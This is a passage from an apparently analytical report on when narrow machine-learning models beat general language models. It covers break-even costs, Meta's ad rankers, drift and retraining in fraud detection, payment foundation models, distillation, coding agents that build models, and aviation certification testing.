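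The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions. The narrow model's running cost is still zero.

| Assumption | Build cost | Saving per document | Break-even, documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol at list price | $100,000 | $0.006 | 17 million |
| 1,500 of the 2,000 input tokens cached | $100,000 | $0.0033 | 30 million |
| Half-price batch processing | $100,000 | $0.003 | 33 million |
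| GPT-6 Luna | $100,000 | $0.0003 | 333 million |
| GPT-6 Sol, cheaper building | $10,000 | $0.006 | 1.7 million |
| GPT-6 Luna, cheaper building | $10,000 | $0.0003 | 33 million |

Caching stores the supplier's processing of text that many prompts share, such as the instructions. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached text. Batch processing is for work that can wait, such as an overnight run of invoices, but not a card payment. TecAdmin reports that Anthropic halves the price of Claude Fable 5.2 for batch work.

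Narrow models become more attractive as they get cheaper to build. If a coding agent writes the training program and a general model labels the examples, a project that would have cost $100,000 might cost $10,000. But OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service and no longer accepts new users, so new customers must find another supplier or fine-tune an open model themselves.

GPT-6 Luna makes the largest difference, if it is accurate enough for the job. Its price is so low that the narrow model's running cost is no longer negligible by comparison. The fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter model in *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* cost about as much per decision as Luna would for one of these documents, which leaves no saving and therefore no break-even volume. The encoders that Valdes Gonzalez tested cost at most about a ninth of that per text. The comparison is rough because the tasks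 differ, but it suggests that cheap general models weaken the cost case for medium-sized fine-tuned models more than for very small ones.

Luna's price has also fallen quickly. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Luna in June 2026 at $1 per million input tokens (Woolf, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, 2026) and cut the price to $0.20 in July (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). By late September, GPT-6 Luna cost $0.10. Earlier, the price of matching GPT-3.5 on a test of general knowledge fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, according to Stanford's AI Index (cited in Libnanews, *Costs of AI*, 2026).

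Prices may not all keep falling this fast. The Stanford figures track the price of a fixed level of performance, and the best models have become cheaper more slowly. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, costs $8 per million input tokens, compared with $10 for Fable 5.1. Competition may explain part of the price cut to GPT-5.6 Luna. Woolf notes that without the cut, the model would have done worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. Some low prices are temporary. TecAdmin reports that the price of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon will double after 30 November.

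### Meta's Adaptive Ranking Model

In March 2026 Meta described its Adaptive Ranking Model, a narrow model that chooses ads on Instagram. It has about a trillion parameters yet responds in roughly 100 milliseconds. Meta gives both figures only as orders of magnitude.

The new model saves computation mainly by analysing a user's history once per request and sharing the result across all the ads. Older ranking models processed each pair of user and ad separately, so they repeated that analysis for every ad. If the history takes *U* operations and each of *k* ads takes *A*, the total falls from *k*(*U* + *A*) to *U* + *kA*. With *U* = 100, *A* = 1 and *k* = 1,000, it falls from 101,000 operations to 1,100.

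Meta also uses less precise numbers in the layers where this does little harm, and combines thousands of small operations into larger ones. The embedding tables approach a terabyte, too much for one graphics processor's memory, so they are split across several. Meta says the model uses 35% of the processors' theoretical capacity.

Meta claims that since the model launched in late 2025, it has raised ad conversions (such as purchases) by 3% and click-through rates by 5% for "targeted users". Meta doesn't explain who these users are, describe a control group or give margins of error, and it has an interest in reporting large gains because it sells the ads. The gains may therefore be smaller than reported. There is better evidence that such a large model can meet the deadline, since Meta runs it on Instagram.

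The case suggests that deadlines limit wasted computation and generality more than they limit model size. As with other very large ad rankers, each request uses only a small part of the parameters. Meta could also remove repeated work because it knew in advance that every request would involve scoring many ads for one person. Developers of a general model have to allow for any prompt. Prompt caching avoids some repeated work, since a language model could process a user's history once and reuse the result, but it would still have to process a description of every ad.

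Another Meta post describes moving work outside the deadline. A large model reads thousands of a user's past actions ahead of time and stores the result as an embedding. When the user opens the app, a lighter model combines the embedding with recent behaviour and the available ads. Meta says extra computation improves results more in the lighter model than in the large one. Because the deadline limits the lighter model's computation, it probably still reduces accuracy somewhat. Tabular foundation models can also do work ahead of time by caching labelled rows.

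Stripe's experience also suggests that tight latency limits don't necessarily keep the smallest models in use. Its fraud system once combined boosted trees with a neural network. Just dropping the trees would have lowered recall by 1.5%, so in 2022 the engineers replaced the combination with a redesigned neural network. Training time fell by over 85%, to less than two hours, and Stripe still reports decisions in under 100 milliseconds. The new model is also narrow, and Stripe switched to it mainly because it was faster to train and easier to improve.

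### Routing between small and large models

A company can also combine the two kinds of model through routing, in which a cheap model handles most cases and passes the difficult ones to a larger model. If the cheap model costs *n* per case, the large model costs *g*, and a share *r* of cases reaches the large model, the average cost per case is *n* + *rg*. In the payment example, sending only 1% of payments to GPT-6 Sol would cut its input bill from $864,000 to $8,640 a day.

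The recorded talk *Multimodal AI for Real-Time Fraud Detection* describes a design of this kind for banks, which it says usually have less than 200 milliseconds to decide. The design combines conventional models with a language model on chips where the bank keeps its data. Meta also routes ad requests, matching the complexity of the model to the user's context, but doesn't say how many requests take each route.

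Routing improves average latency more than tail latency. If the language model takes two seconds and receives 2% of payments, the P99 latency for the whole system is at least two seconds. A bank might therefore use the language model only where a delay is acceptable, for example to decide whether to phone a customer after declining a payment.

As in a ranking cascade, the language model can't correct mistakes in cases it never receives. Suppose the trees miss 20 of 100 frauds and are confident that 15 of those 20 payments are honest. Even a perfect language model could then catch only five more. The bank could lower the threshold for passing payments on, but that would raise the cost and the number of slow decisions.

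Routing documents with unfamiliar layouts to a general model only slightly weakens the financial case for building a narrow one. If 10% of documents still go to GPT-6 Sol, the average saving falls from $0.006 to $0.0054 per document, and the break-even volume rises from about 17 million to 19 million documents.

But the cheap model can also be a general one. GPT-6 Luna costs a hundredth as much as GPT-6 Astra, so a company with a few thousand invoices could route them between those two without building a model of its own. A payment network would have more reason to keep its trees as the cheap model, since they are faster than Luna and cost far less to run.

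## Private behavioural data, drift and retraining

Besides speed and price, a common argument for narrow models is based on private data. Supporters argue that a firm's own logs of clicks and payments are the best evidence of what a customer will do next. General-purpose models have not seen those logs, and the patterns in them change quickly, so they expect a model that the firm keeps training on its logs to stay ahead of any general model, however capable.

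The evidence that private logs are valuable is stronger than the evidence for rapid change. Even if every step of the argument is right, the advantage belongs to the firm that holds the data, and that firm could train one large model on the logs instead of many small ones.

### What private logs add

*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) reports that features recording the history of a user or an ad were far more useful for predicting clicks than any others.

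Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking*, measured how much a longer user history helps at Yandex. They took the company's existing ranker for search ads, a CatBoost model with about a thousand input columns, and added a click prediction from a transformer that had read the user's past searches and clicks. With the last 200 events, log loss, a penalty that is largest for confident wrong predictions, fell by 7.3 points on their scale. With 8,000 events it fell by 16.2 points, but that version was too slow for live use.

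General models contain some relevant knowledge, such as what a pawnshop is. Adding it to a bank's own model can evidently help, but not reliably. In *PRAGMA*, Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) tested this at Revolut, a banking app, by adding a pretrained text model to a network that had learned from customers' transactions. Predictions of loan defaults improved by 16.1% on PR-AUC, which averages precision over all levels of recall. Product recommendations got 6.4% worse, and results on most other tasks changed little.

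### Covariate shift and concept drift

Suppose a bank trains a fraud model in a month when it handles 10,000 payments. The table shows two ways a later month could differ.

| Month | Shop payments (fraud rate) | Online payments (fraud rate) | Frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training month | 9,000 (0.1%) | 1,000 (1%) | 19 |
| Covariate shift | 7,000 (0.1%) | 3,000 (1%) | 37 |
| Concept drift | 9,000 (0.1%) | 1,000 (4%) | 49 |

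In covariate shift, the mix of inputs *p*(*x*) changes but the relation *p*(*y* | *x*) between inputs and outcome stays the same. For example, fraud nearly doubles because more people shop online, but the model's estimate of 1% for an online payment is still right. In concept drift, *p*(*y* | *x*) changes. For example, the true fraud rate for online payments rises to 4%, but the model still estimates 1%. If the bank asks for a code whenever the estimated risk exceeds 2%, it will not ask any online customers for one, even though their true risk is above that threshold.

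*A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) distinguishes virtual from real concept drift, while *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. A model may therefore still work even when drift is reported.

The bank could notice the covariate shift the same day by counting online payments, but it has to know which payments were fraudulent to notice the concept drift.

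### Late and missing labels

A bank often learns of a fraud only through a chargeback, when the cardholder disputes the payment and the bank reverses it. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives a delay of 30 to 180 days for fraud labels and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before they evaluate a fraud model.

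A fraudulent payment looks legitimate in the data until someone disputes it. Suppose the fraud rate for online payments rose from 1% to 4% last week, but only a quarter of the victims have complained so far. Last week's data would still show a rate of 1%, so a model retrained on them would not reflect the increase.

Fraud teams can get some labels sooner by having investigators check suspicious payments. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system with two classifiers. One learns from investigators' verdicts on recent alerts, and the other from older payments with delayed labels. The system takes a weighted combination of their scores.

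Investigators see only the payments the model flagged, which creates a feedback loop. If the bank declines a payment, nobody finds out whether it was honest, so it gets no reliable label. Suppose the model starts declining every payment to a certain marketplace after a burst of fraud. The criminals move on, but the new training data contain no approved payments to that marketplace, so the model never learns that the marketplace is safe again. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) lists random auditing as one way labels can arrive. The bank could approve a random 1% of the payments it would otherwise decline, and give each of them 100 times the usual weight in training, though this would let some fraud through.

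Recommenders have a similar loop with items they never show. But clicks on the items they do show usually come within seconds or minutes, so engineers can use them almost immediately. Purchases and some responses to ads take longer. Twitter's *Improving engagement on digital ads with delayed feedback* (2019) describes this problem. Continuous training therefore suits click prediction better than fraud detection, even though fraud is often cited as an example of fast change.

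### Measured costs of an old model

Facebook's engineers found in 2014 that fresher data improved click predictions slightly, but much less than one good new feature did. Recent measurements from advertising also show that predictions get slightly but steadily worse as a model's training data ages.

Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *X-split Argus*, froze an ad ranker's parameters and tested it on single days up to four days after its last training data, while keeping users' histories up to date. Measured by normalised entropy (the model's log loss divided by the log loss from always predicting the average click rate), the ranker's advantage over the production system shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day. Its advantage in their main test was 0.81%, so at that rate it would disappear in about 16 days, although nobody tested it for that long. The team now fine-tunes the model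 every day on clicks from the latest three days.

Ovchinnikov and colleagues tested two kinds of age separately. Using stored summaries of users' histories that were five days old cost 0.38 points of gain, while using a six-month-old model cost 3.40 points. They conclude that retraining matters much more than refreshing the summaries. But five days is a much shorter time than six months. If both losses build up evenly, a day's delay in the summaries costs about four times as much as a day's delay in retraining. The six-month-old model also seems to have kept most of its value, since the deployed design gained 11.7 points in total. (Two of the researchers worked on both ad studies, so the results aren't fully independent.)

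In fraud detection, *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) reports a larger decline. The F1 score of an anomaly detector trained once fell from 0.27 in the first of four successive periods to 0.20 in the last. The best retrained version scored only 0.22 in the last period. Some of the decline may be due to fraud becoming rarer between the second and third periods, which tends to lower F1 even if the model is no worse at telling fraud from honest payments.

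Other risk models have stayed accurate without retraining. *Tree Boosting Methods for Balanced and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) describes a model that was trained once and averaged an F1 of 0.87 over five successive batches of cases, although its score fell slightly in the last two. Retraining it before each batch produced the same average. *MANTIS* (2025) describes a detector of malicious web domains, whose owners also have reason to evade detection. Its precision stayed within about 3% for three weeks without retraining, but its developers still retrain it daily because they have the resources to do so.

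How often to retrain depends on the cost of retraining as well as the speed of change. Suppose retraining a bank's model costs *C*, and each day since the last retraining adds *a* to the daily cost of errors. If the bank retrains every *T* days, the average daily cost is *C*/*T* + *aT*/2, which is lowest at *T* = √(2*C*/*a*). With *C* = $10,000 and *a* = $200, the bank should retrain every ten days. If automation cut *C* to $100, it should retrain every day.

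Few firms seem to make this calculation. *When to Retrain* (2026) notes that production systems commonly follow a fixed schedule, partly because there is little evidence about when more sophisticated approaches work better. Some banks don't have even a fixed schedule. *ChequeMark* (2026) describes a model for detecting fraud in after-hours business deposits. Its developers had not yet deployed a retraining pipeline, and they recommend that staff approve each retraining. A narrow model can therefore stay in use for a long time without the continuous training that is supposed to justify using it.

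### Online training

In online training, a model keeps learning from new events while it serves users. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou et al., 2022) describes how ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, does this. When the system shows somebody a video or an ad, it records the inputs the model used. When the person clicks, a program matches the click to those inputs and produces a training example. If the person takes days to respond, the system keeps the inputs on disk until then. Training machines adjust their copy of the model as examples arrive, then send the changes to the machines that serve users.

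A full copy of the model takes up several terabytes, so ByteDance sends only the embeddings that have changed, at intervals of minutes. If 100,000 embeddings change in a minute and each takes four kilobytes, the update is about 400 megabytes. The rest of the network changes more slowly, and ByteDance updates it once a day. The minute-level updates therefore mostly revise the model's information about particular users and items, such as a song that became popular at lunchtime, without changing how the network combines that information.

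Liu and colleagues measured the benefit of updating a click model by training it on five days of public ad data, then updating it at different intervals over the next two days. AUC is the chance that the model scores a random clicked ad higher than a random unclicked one.

| Update interval | AUC with updates | AUC without updates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
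| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

Most of the benefit came from updating every few hours, and shortening the interval from one hour to 30 minutes added almost nothing. In a live test on one of ByteDance's ad models, online training raised AUC by 14% to 18%. That is at least 30 times the relative gain in the simulation, and the paper gives no starting score, so the simulation probably gives a more reliable estimate of the effect's size.

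Online training can also leave parts of a model out of date. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Staleness Aware Incremental Learning for CTR Prediction*, point out that an embedding doesn't change if its user or product is missing from the newest data. After a summer of updates, for example, a shop's model might be poor at predicting this year's demand for ski boots. The paper's remedy is to mix selected older examples into the new data. Fraud models also need older examples, because criminals sometimes retry old tricks to see whether the system still catches them, as *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) explains.

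### Payment foundation models

Several payment companies have each used their private data to build one large model for many tasks. Revolut's PRAGMA learned from 24 billion events in the records of 26 million users, including payments, trades and taps in the app. During pretraining, the network learned to predict hidden parts of these records. For each task, such as credit scoring, engineers then added and trained small matrices with 2–4% as many parameters as the network.

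The table gives results for the version with 100 million parameters. The last column compares this version with the same network trained from scratch on the one task.

| Task | Measure | Change from Revolut's task-specific model | Change from training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | PR-AUC | +98.0% | +13.0% |
| Fraud | Precision | +12.3% | +8.0% |
| Fraud | Recall | +66.4% | +17.0% |
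| Product recommendation | Mean average precision | +31.5% | +10.3% |
| Recurring payments | F1 | +5.8% | +0.6% |
| Lifetime value | PR-AUC | +0.3% | +0.4% |

Pretraining accounted for less than half of the gain in credit scoring. The network trained from scratch must already have been about 75% better than the old model (1.98/1.13 ≈ 1.75), presumably because it was large and could read the full event history. A bank could have achieved that improvement with a separate network for each task. Pretraining still helped on every task, and sharing one network should reduce maintenance.

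Revolut reports only relative figures, so a 98% gain could mean a rise from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 79%. The tests used past records, so they don't show how much money the model would save in production.

Visa uses more than 100 machine-learning models. *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a single model that predicts a cardholder's next transaction and how the payment network will respond to the current one. According to *CADENCE* (2026), Visa trained it on six billion card transactions. *TREASURE* reports that the model improved the detection of abnormal behaviour by 111% over Visa's production systems. It also reports that the model's embeddings improved a recommendation model, but gives the improvement as 104% in one place and 90% in another. These figures are all relative, so their practical importance is hard to judge.

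Pretraining is particularly useful when labels are late or scarce, because a network can learn what ordinary payments look like before any chargebacks arrive. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026) reports that, in both groups of merchants tested, Ant International's pretrained card-payment model did better with a quarter of the fraud labels than a model trained from scratch did with all of them.

If these results hold up in service, private data will be a reason to use one domain foundation model rather than many small models. Nubank, a Brazilian bank, has taken a similar approach with nuFormer, which Ostroukhov and colleagues discuss as related work. However, large models take longer to retrain. Pretraining the biggest version of PRAGMA took about two weeks on 32 processors, and fine-tuning took between 12 hours and a few days. Stripe can train its fraud network in under two hours. A bank whose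 fraud patterns changed every week might prefer the smaller network, or keep the large one fixed and retrain only the added matrices.

### Fresh data in a prompt

A general model can use a bank's data without having learned it in training. The bank could put a customer's latest payments in the prompt, or let the model look them up with a tool. Chronos-2 and the tabular foundation models already work this way, but their developers trained them for that kind of data.

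The X-split Argus test comes closest to measuring whether fresh inputs can replace retraining. The ad ranker always had up-to-date user histories, but its advantage still shrank each day. One likely reason is that a user's history can't show what has changed for other users, such as a scam that started targeting them this morning. A tool could supply that information, for example by returning the share of a merchant's recent payments that customers have disputed. But engineers could give a tree model the same number as an extra column, so it wouldn't favour the general model.

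Long histories are also awkward to put in a prompt. Ostroukhov and colleagues argue that writing bank records as text wastes tokens on field names and splits amounts into fragments that obscure their size. PRAGMA can read 6,500 events per customer. At 40 tokens each, those events would fill 260,000 tokens and cost about $0.52 per payment at GPT-6 Sol's list price. The bank could send only the latest 200 events for under two cents, but at Yandex a history that short gave less than half the gain of the full one.

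None of these studies compared a current general-purpose language model, given fresh records, with a continuously trained narrow model. Giving a general-purpose model fresh records seems most promising for disputed business payments, where an investigator has hours to decide and much of the evidence is in emails and invoices.

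## General models as teachers, labellers and builders

A general-purpose model can help a bank build a better narrow model, even if it is too slow to approve card payments itself and has no information about the bank's customers. It can label training examples, supply embeddings as inputs, act as the teacher in distillation, or write the code that builds the narrow model.

Some of the large models that help in these ways are not general-purpose, however, and the biggest documented teacher is one of them.

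### Meta's GEM

Meta uses its Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM) as a teacher for the models that choose ads on Facebook and Instagram. In August 2026 Meta said GEM had trillions of sparse parameters and billions of dense ones. The sparse parameters are in embedding tables, which other large ad rankers also have, and the dense ones make up the rest of the network, which does most of the calculation.

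GEM passes what it learns to hundreds of smaller user-facing models, each predicting an outcome such as clicks or purchases in one part of an app. According to Meta, GEM directly teaches the major models that use the same kinds of data as GEM. For others, it first teaches an intermediate model for one domain, which then teaches the user-facing models.

Distillation helps partly because clicks are rare. Suppose a user scrolls past an ad for running shoes. The log records a 0, as it would for an ad she would never consider. If GEM, the teacher, estimates a 4% chance of a click from thousands of her past actions, the student can learn from that estimate as well as from the 0. A typical training loss is (1 − λ)·ℓ(*y*, *s*) + λ·ℓ(*t*, *s*), where *y* is the outcome, *s* the student's estimate, *t* the teacher's estimate, ℓ a penalty for disagreement and λ the weight on the teacher. Meta's students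 also reuse some of the larger models' parameters and learned features.

The teacher's estimates can be out of date by the time the students train on them, because training and running GEM takes time. Meta therefore uses a Student Adapter, a small component that learns from the latest outcomes how to correct the estimates. Suppose GEM predicts an average click rate of 2% for a group of ads, but the actual rate rises to 3% when a sale begins. The adapter learns to raise those estimates to about 3%, and the students train on the corrected values. Its corrections are probably less reliable for ads that few people have seen, because it has fewer recent outcomes to learn from.

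Meta claims that GEM raised ad conversions by 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook Feed in the second quarter of 2025. As with its Adaptive Ranking Model, Meta describes no control group and gives no margins of error. Its continued investment is some further evidence that GEM works. The computation used to train GEM grew fourfold in the year to August 2026. Training also came to use 20–25% of the processors' theoretical capacity, double the earlier share, so the fourfold growth may have required only about twice as much hardware.

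GEM is as big as a large language model and borrows from the design of one, but Meta trains it on ads and on records of what people do in its apps. It is a domain foundation model and can't answer a question such as which running shoes suit flat feet. Even the software for training language models did not transfer well, because users' histories range from hundreds to tens of thousands of tokens, and padding them to equal length would waste up to half of the computation.

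Meta plans to build a unified model that would rank both ads and ordinary posts and could eventually replace some of its user-facing models. It doesn't say whether GEM has changed the number of those models.

### Labels for App Store search

Apple's App Store search ranker learns from clicks and downloads, and from human judges' ratings of how well an app matches a search. Ratings are much scarcer than clicks, so Christakopoulou, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Search Relevance*, tested whether Apple's own language models could supply more of them.

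A model with 30 billion parameters and a few examples in its prompt scored an F1 of 0.38 against the human ratings, while a model a tenth of that size scored 0.80 after the team fine-tuned it on earlier ratings. The team used the smaller model to produce millions of labels in several languages, then added them to the ranker's training data without changing the ranker's design.

In a worldwide live test, the share of search sessions with at least one download rose by 0.24%, a statistically significant gain. The biggest improvements came on rare searches, where there are few clicks to learn from. The two rankers differed only in their training data, so this result is easier to interpret than most of the live tests of recommenders.

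Christakopoulou and colleagues call the fine-tuned model cost-effective but give no figures. List prices give some idea of the cost elsewhere. Five million labels at 500 tokens each would cost about $5,000 with GPT-6 Sol, $250 with GPT-6 Luna, or $500,000 with human judges paid ten cents a label. A company pays for the labels once, but would pay for every search if it used the language model as the ranker.

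### Distillation in shopping search

Several other search engines use language models to train BERT-style encoders, much as Yandex and Waymo distil their own large models. *Optimizing Generative Ranking Relevance via Reinforcement Learning in Xiaohongshu Search* (2025) describes a student model at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social app, that has 100 million parameters and answers 95% of requests within about 20 milliseconds.

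Students can be almost as accurate as their teachers. In *From Reasoning LLMs to BERT* (2025), a six-layer student scored an F1 of 0.708, compared with 0.717 for its teacher. *CSRM-LLM* (2025) reports that a student used in online shopping reached 96.8% accuracy on one task, compared with 74.2% for the old model, which had the same architecture but had learned directly from relevance labels. If that test was fair, the old model's weakness was its training, not its size.

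Gains in live systems are smaller. Engineers at the Chinese retailer JD.com tested a distilled student model on 10,000 representative searches. The share of searches with at least one irrelevant product in the top ten fell from 11.97% to 11.65%, according to *Graph-GRPO* (2026).

### Satellite embeddings in a simple classifier

A large model can also produce the inputs for simpler models. In *AlphaEarth Foundations*, Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues (2025) present a Google model that turns a year of satellite and other observations into an embedding of 64 numbers for each ten-metre square of land. They tested the embeddings on 15 mapping tasks, using only linear models and a method that copies the labels of the most similar examples. Errors were about 24% lower on average than with the next-best source of inputs.

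In *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps*, Mughees, Montefoschi and colleagues (2026) used these embeddings to find cultivated land in Maine. They kept the large model frozen and trained only small classifiers on the embeddings, with labels from an official US crop map. One classifier was a logistic regression, *p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *b*)), where *x* is the embedding and *p* is the chance that the land is cultivated. It has 64 weights *w* and one constant *b*, so the trained part is about as small as a credit scorecard.

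The best small classifiers were right about 93.7% of the time on areas held out from training. A classifier that always answered "uncultivated" would have been right for about 78% of the land in the dataset. Logistic regression came within 0.3 points of boosted trees because the embeddings had already captured the useful patterns, so a more complicated classifier could add little.

The team also asked two people to classify 385 points from images. A random forest trained on the embeddings agreed with these people at 95.3% of the points, while the official map that had supplied its training labels agreed at 91.7%. The classifier may have averaged out some of the map's random errors. But all the points came from one block of land, so this doesn't show that the new map is better across the state.

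### Coding agents that build models

*Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a coding agent wrote a program to predict whether a Reddit comment broke a given rule, using 2,029 labelled comments. The program used a text-embedding model to compare each comment with the rule and some examples, counted web links, and fed the results into a logistic regression. It held out one rule at a time to test whether the classifier would work on unfamiliar rules.

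The usual test of such agents is MLE-bench, which consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model. Agents win a medal by matching the scores of the best human teams. An early agent running OpenAI's o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of the competitions, and a later system reached 65.3%, according to *ScienceFlow* (2026).

These rates probably overstate how well agents would do on a new problem. Jin and colleagues point out that an agent with web access could find the winning solution to the competition it is working on, and the leaderboard has paused new submissions partly over such concerns. Medal counts can also depend on very few tasks. In *MLE-World* (2026), one task produced 17 of the 31 gold medals. Kaggle also supplies the data and a measure of success, which a company would normally have to work out for itself.

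YouTube provides better evidence. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro that improve the models that rank videos. One agent proposes code changes, trains models and scores them on recorded data. Another picks the most promising candidates for live tests and stops testing those that do badly. Both read a shared history of what has worked. People supply the initial research idea and review the results.

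The agents found a better training method for one ranker, which raised an unnamed site-wide measure by 0.06% (95% interval 0.03% to 0.09%). They also rewrote the definition of a good recommendation used to train the ranker. On the site-wide measure, the agents' improvements beat, on average, 64% of those engineers had launched by hand over six months. The number of experiments the team ran each week rose from between one and ten to about 100. The language model cost about $20,000 over six months.

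That figure leaves out the cost of training all the extra models. Running more experiments also produces more results that look good by chance. If 100 useless changes each went through a live test, two or three would probably look like significant improvements. The agents test changes on recorded data first, which should reduce this problem. Engineers, too, launch some changes that only looked good by chance.

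Agents seem better at refining models than at inventing them. *AutoRSE* (2026) gave agents six strong recommendation models to improve. The agents improved five but rarely changed the core algorithm. Agents in these systems do some of the work that Drexler assigned to a development service, although people still choose the goals and usually approve the launch.

### Why cheaper building could mean more narrow models

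Companies leave many narrow models unbuilt or neglected because engineers are expensive. Meta (2026) reports that with its Ranking Engineer Agent, three engineers proposed improvements to eight ad models, work that used to take two engineers per model. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year, the staff cost per model falls from $600,000 to about $113,000, so work on a model that could earn an extra $200,000 a year becomes worthwhile.

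*Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) describes a related agent at Meta. Meta has dozens of ad-ranking models for different purposes, and senior engineers rarely get round to most of them. The agent takes a technique that worked on one model and tries it on similar ones. Gao and colleagues say the largest gains came on the models that had received the least attention, although they measured these gains only on recorded data. The agent sometimes called functions that didn't exist or promoted a change after one lucky run, so engineers review its work at each stage.

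However, agents could also make it easier to merge thirty old models into one. Each extra model needs monitoring, and cheap general models such as GPT-6 Luna can be used for the same small jobs instead. None of these companies reports how many models it had before and after introducing agents, so an increase in the number of models is still a prediction.

### Inherited errors

A student model can learn its teacher's mistakes. Random mistakes do limited harm because the student can still learn the right pattern from enough examples, as may have happened with the Maine map. Consistent mistakes are worse because more examples reinforce them. If a language model always labels apps with Welsh descriptions as irrelevant, a ranker trained on more of its labels will rank those apps low more reliably. Preply's small grammar model similarly missed more than half of the cases when it learned from GPT-5.4's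 unreviewed annotations.

Such errors are hard to notice if the same language model also labels the test data, because the student model is then scored as correct when it repeats them. Apple avoided this by keeping some human ratings for testing the ranker. A company that replaced all human labelling with a language model would lose that check.

### Dependence and classification

A narrow model can also depend on a supplier its users never see. Google has published AlphaEarth's embeddings but not the model, so outsiders can't fine-tune it, as *OlmoEarth* (2025) notes. A mapping agency with its own 65-number classifier would still need Google to publish next year's embeddings before it could map next year's crops. If Google changed the embedding model, the 64 numbers in each embedding would mean something different, and the agency would have to retrain the classifier.

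Such systems don't fit neatly into a count of narrow and general models:

| System | Large model's contribution | Is the large model general-purpose? | What produces the output | If the large model disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's ads | Teaches smaller models | No: trained on ads and behaviour | Hundreds of ad models | They would run, but lose their teacher |
| App Store search | Labels | Originally, then fine-tuned for one task | A search ranker | It would run, without new labels |
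| Maine cropland map | Embeddings | No: trained mainly on Earth observations | A small classifier | It could not map new years |
| Reddit rule checker | Embeddings | Broad text, but only one kind of output | A logistic regression | It could not read new comments |
| YouTube ranking | Code changes | Yes | A video ranker | It would run, but improve more slowly |

All five systems are narrow when classified by the model that produces their output. YouTube's ranker would count as general if the test were whether a general-purpose model helped build it, and the App Store's arguably would too. A government inventory would probably list the App Store ranker as non-generative AI, even though a language model wrote millions of its training labels. An inventory could avoid some of this confusion by recording separately which model produces a system's output, which models the system needs in daily use,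 and which models its developers used to build it.

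## Certification and validation rules

Safety rules make open-ended systems hard to certify, which may be another reason narrow models last. But the rules mostly restrict what a system does and the conditions it works in. They seldom restrict the size of the model or the breadth of its training data, and large models are already used in hospitals and on public roads.

### What a regulator needs to know

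In a conference paper for other aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) suggests what to ask a company that wants to sell, for example, a camera system that finds the runway when an airliner comes in to land. The questions cover the system's task, the limits on where it may operate, the evidence for normal and abnormal conditions, and how anyone would notice if its performance got worse. Regulators of medical scanners and bank loans want to know much the same things. These questions are easier to answer for a runway finder than for a general assistant in the cockpit.

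| What the regulator needs | Runway finder | Assistant that answers any question from the crew |
|---|---|---|
| A stated purpose | Locate the corners of the runway in the picture | "Help the crew", which could influence almost any decision |
| A range of operating conditions | Listed airports, daylight, visibility above five kilometres | Any question, in any phase of flight |
| Test evidence | Position errors in metres, measured across those conditions | A sample of future questions, with an agreed answer to each |
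| Control of changes | Repeat the same tests on each new version | An update may improve some answers and spoil others that nobody tests |

Engineers call the range of conditions a system is designed to handle its operational design domain. If six conditions matter for the runway finder and each has ten levels, there are a million combinations, which a simulator could work through. A 500-token question drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^2500 possible forms. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the number of possible camera images is also astronomical, and rain can smear the lens even in permitted weather. A narrow task therefore still needs a carefully written domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, a 2026 paper from the German Aerospace Center, notes that EASA's approach depends on such definitions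 but gives developers no further guidance on writing them.

### How many tests a rare failure needs

If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance that it passes all *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*np*). To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, a company needs that chance to be at most 5%. This gives *n* = ln(20)/*p*, or about 3/*p*. Showing that a system fails less than once in a thousand trials therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4,700.

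Large aircraft have a much stricter target. The usual limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion per flight hour, so the test would need three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would take more than 800 years to log that many. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, at NASA, used this kind of calculation in 1993 to argue that testing alone can't establish the reliability of life-critical software, whether or not it involves machine learning.

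The formula also assumes that the trials resemble future use. The maker of a runway finder can choose test landings with a mix of weather and airports that matches expected use, but the maker of a general assistant would have to guess what pilots will ask, and pilots would probably ask different things once they knew what it could do. When the model is updated, test hours from earlier versions also don't fully count as evidence for the new one.

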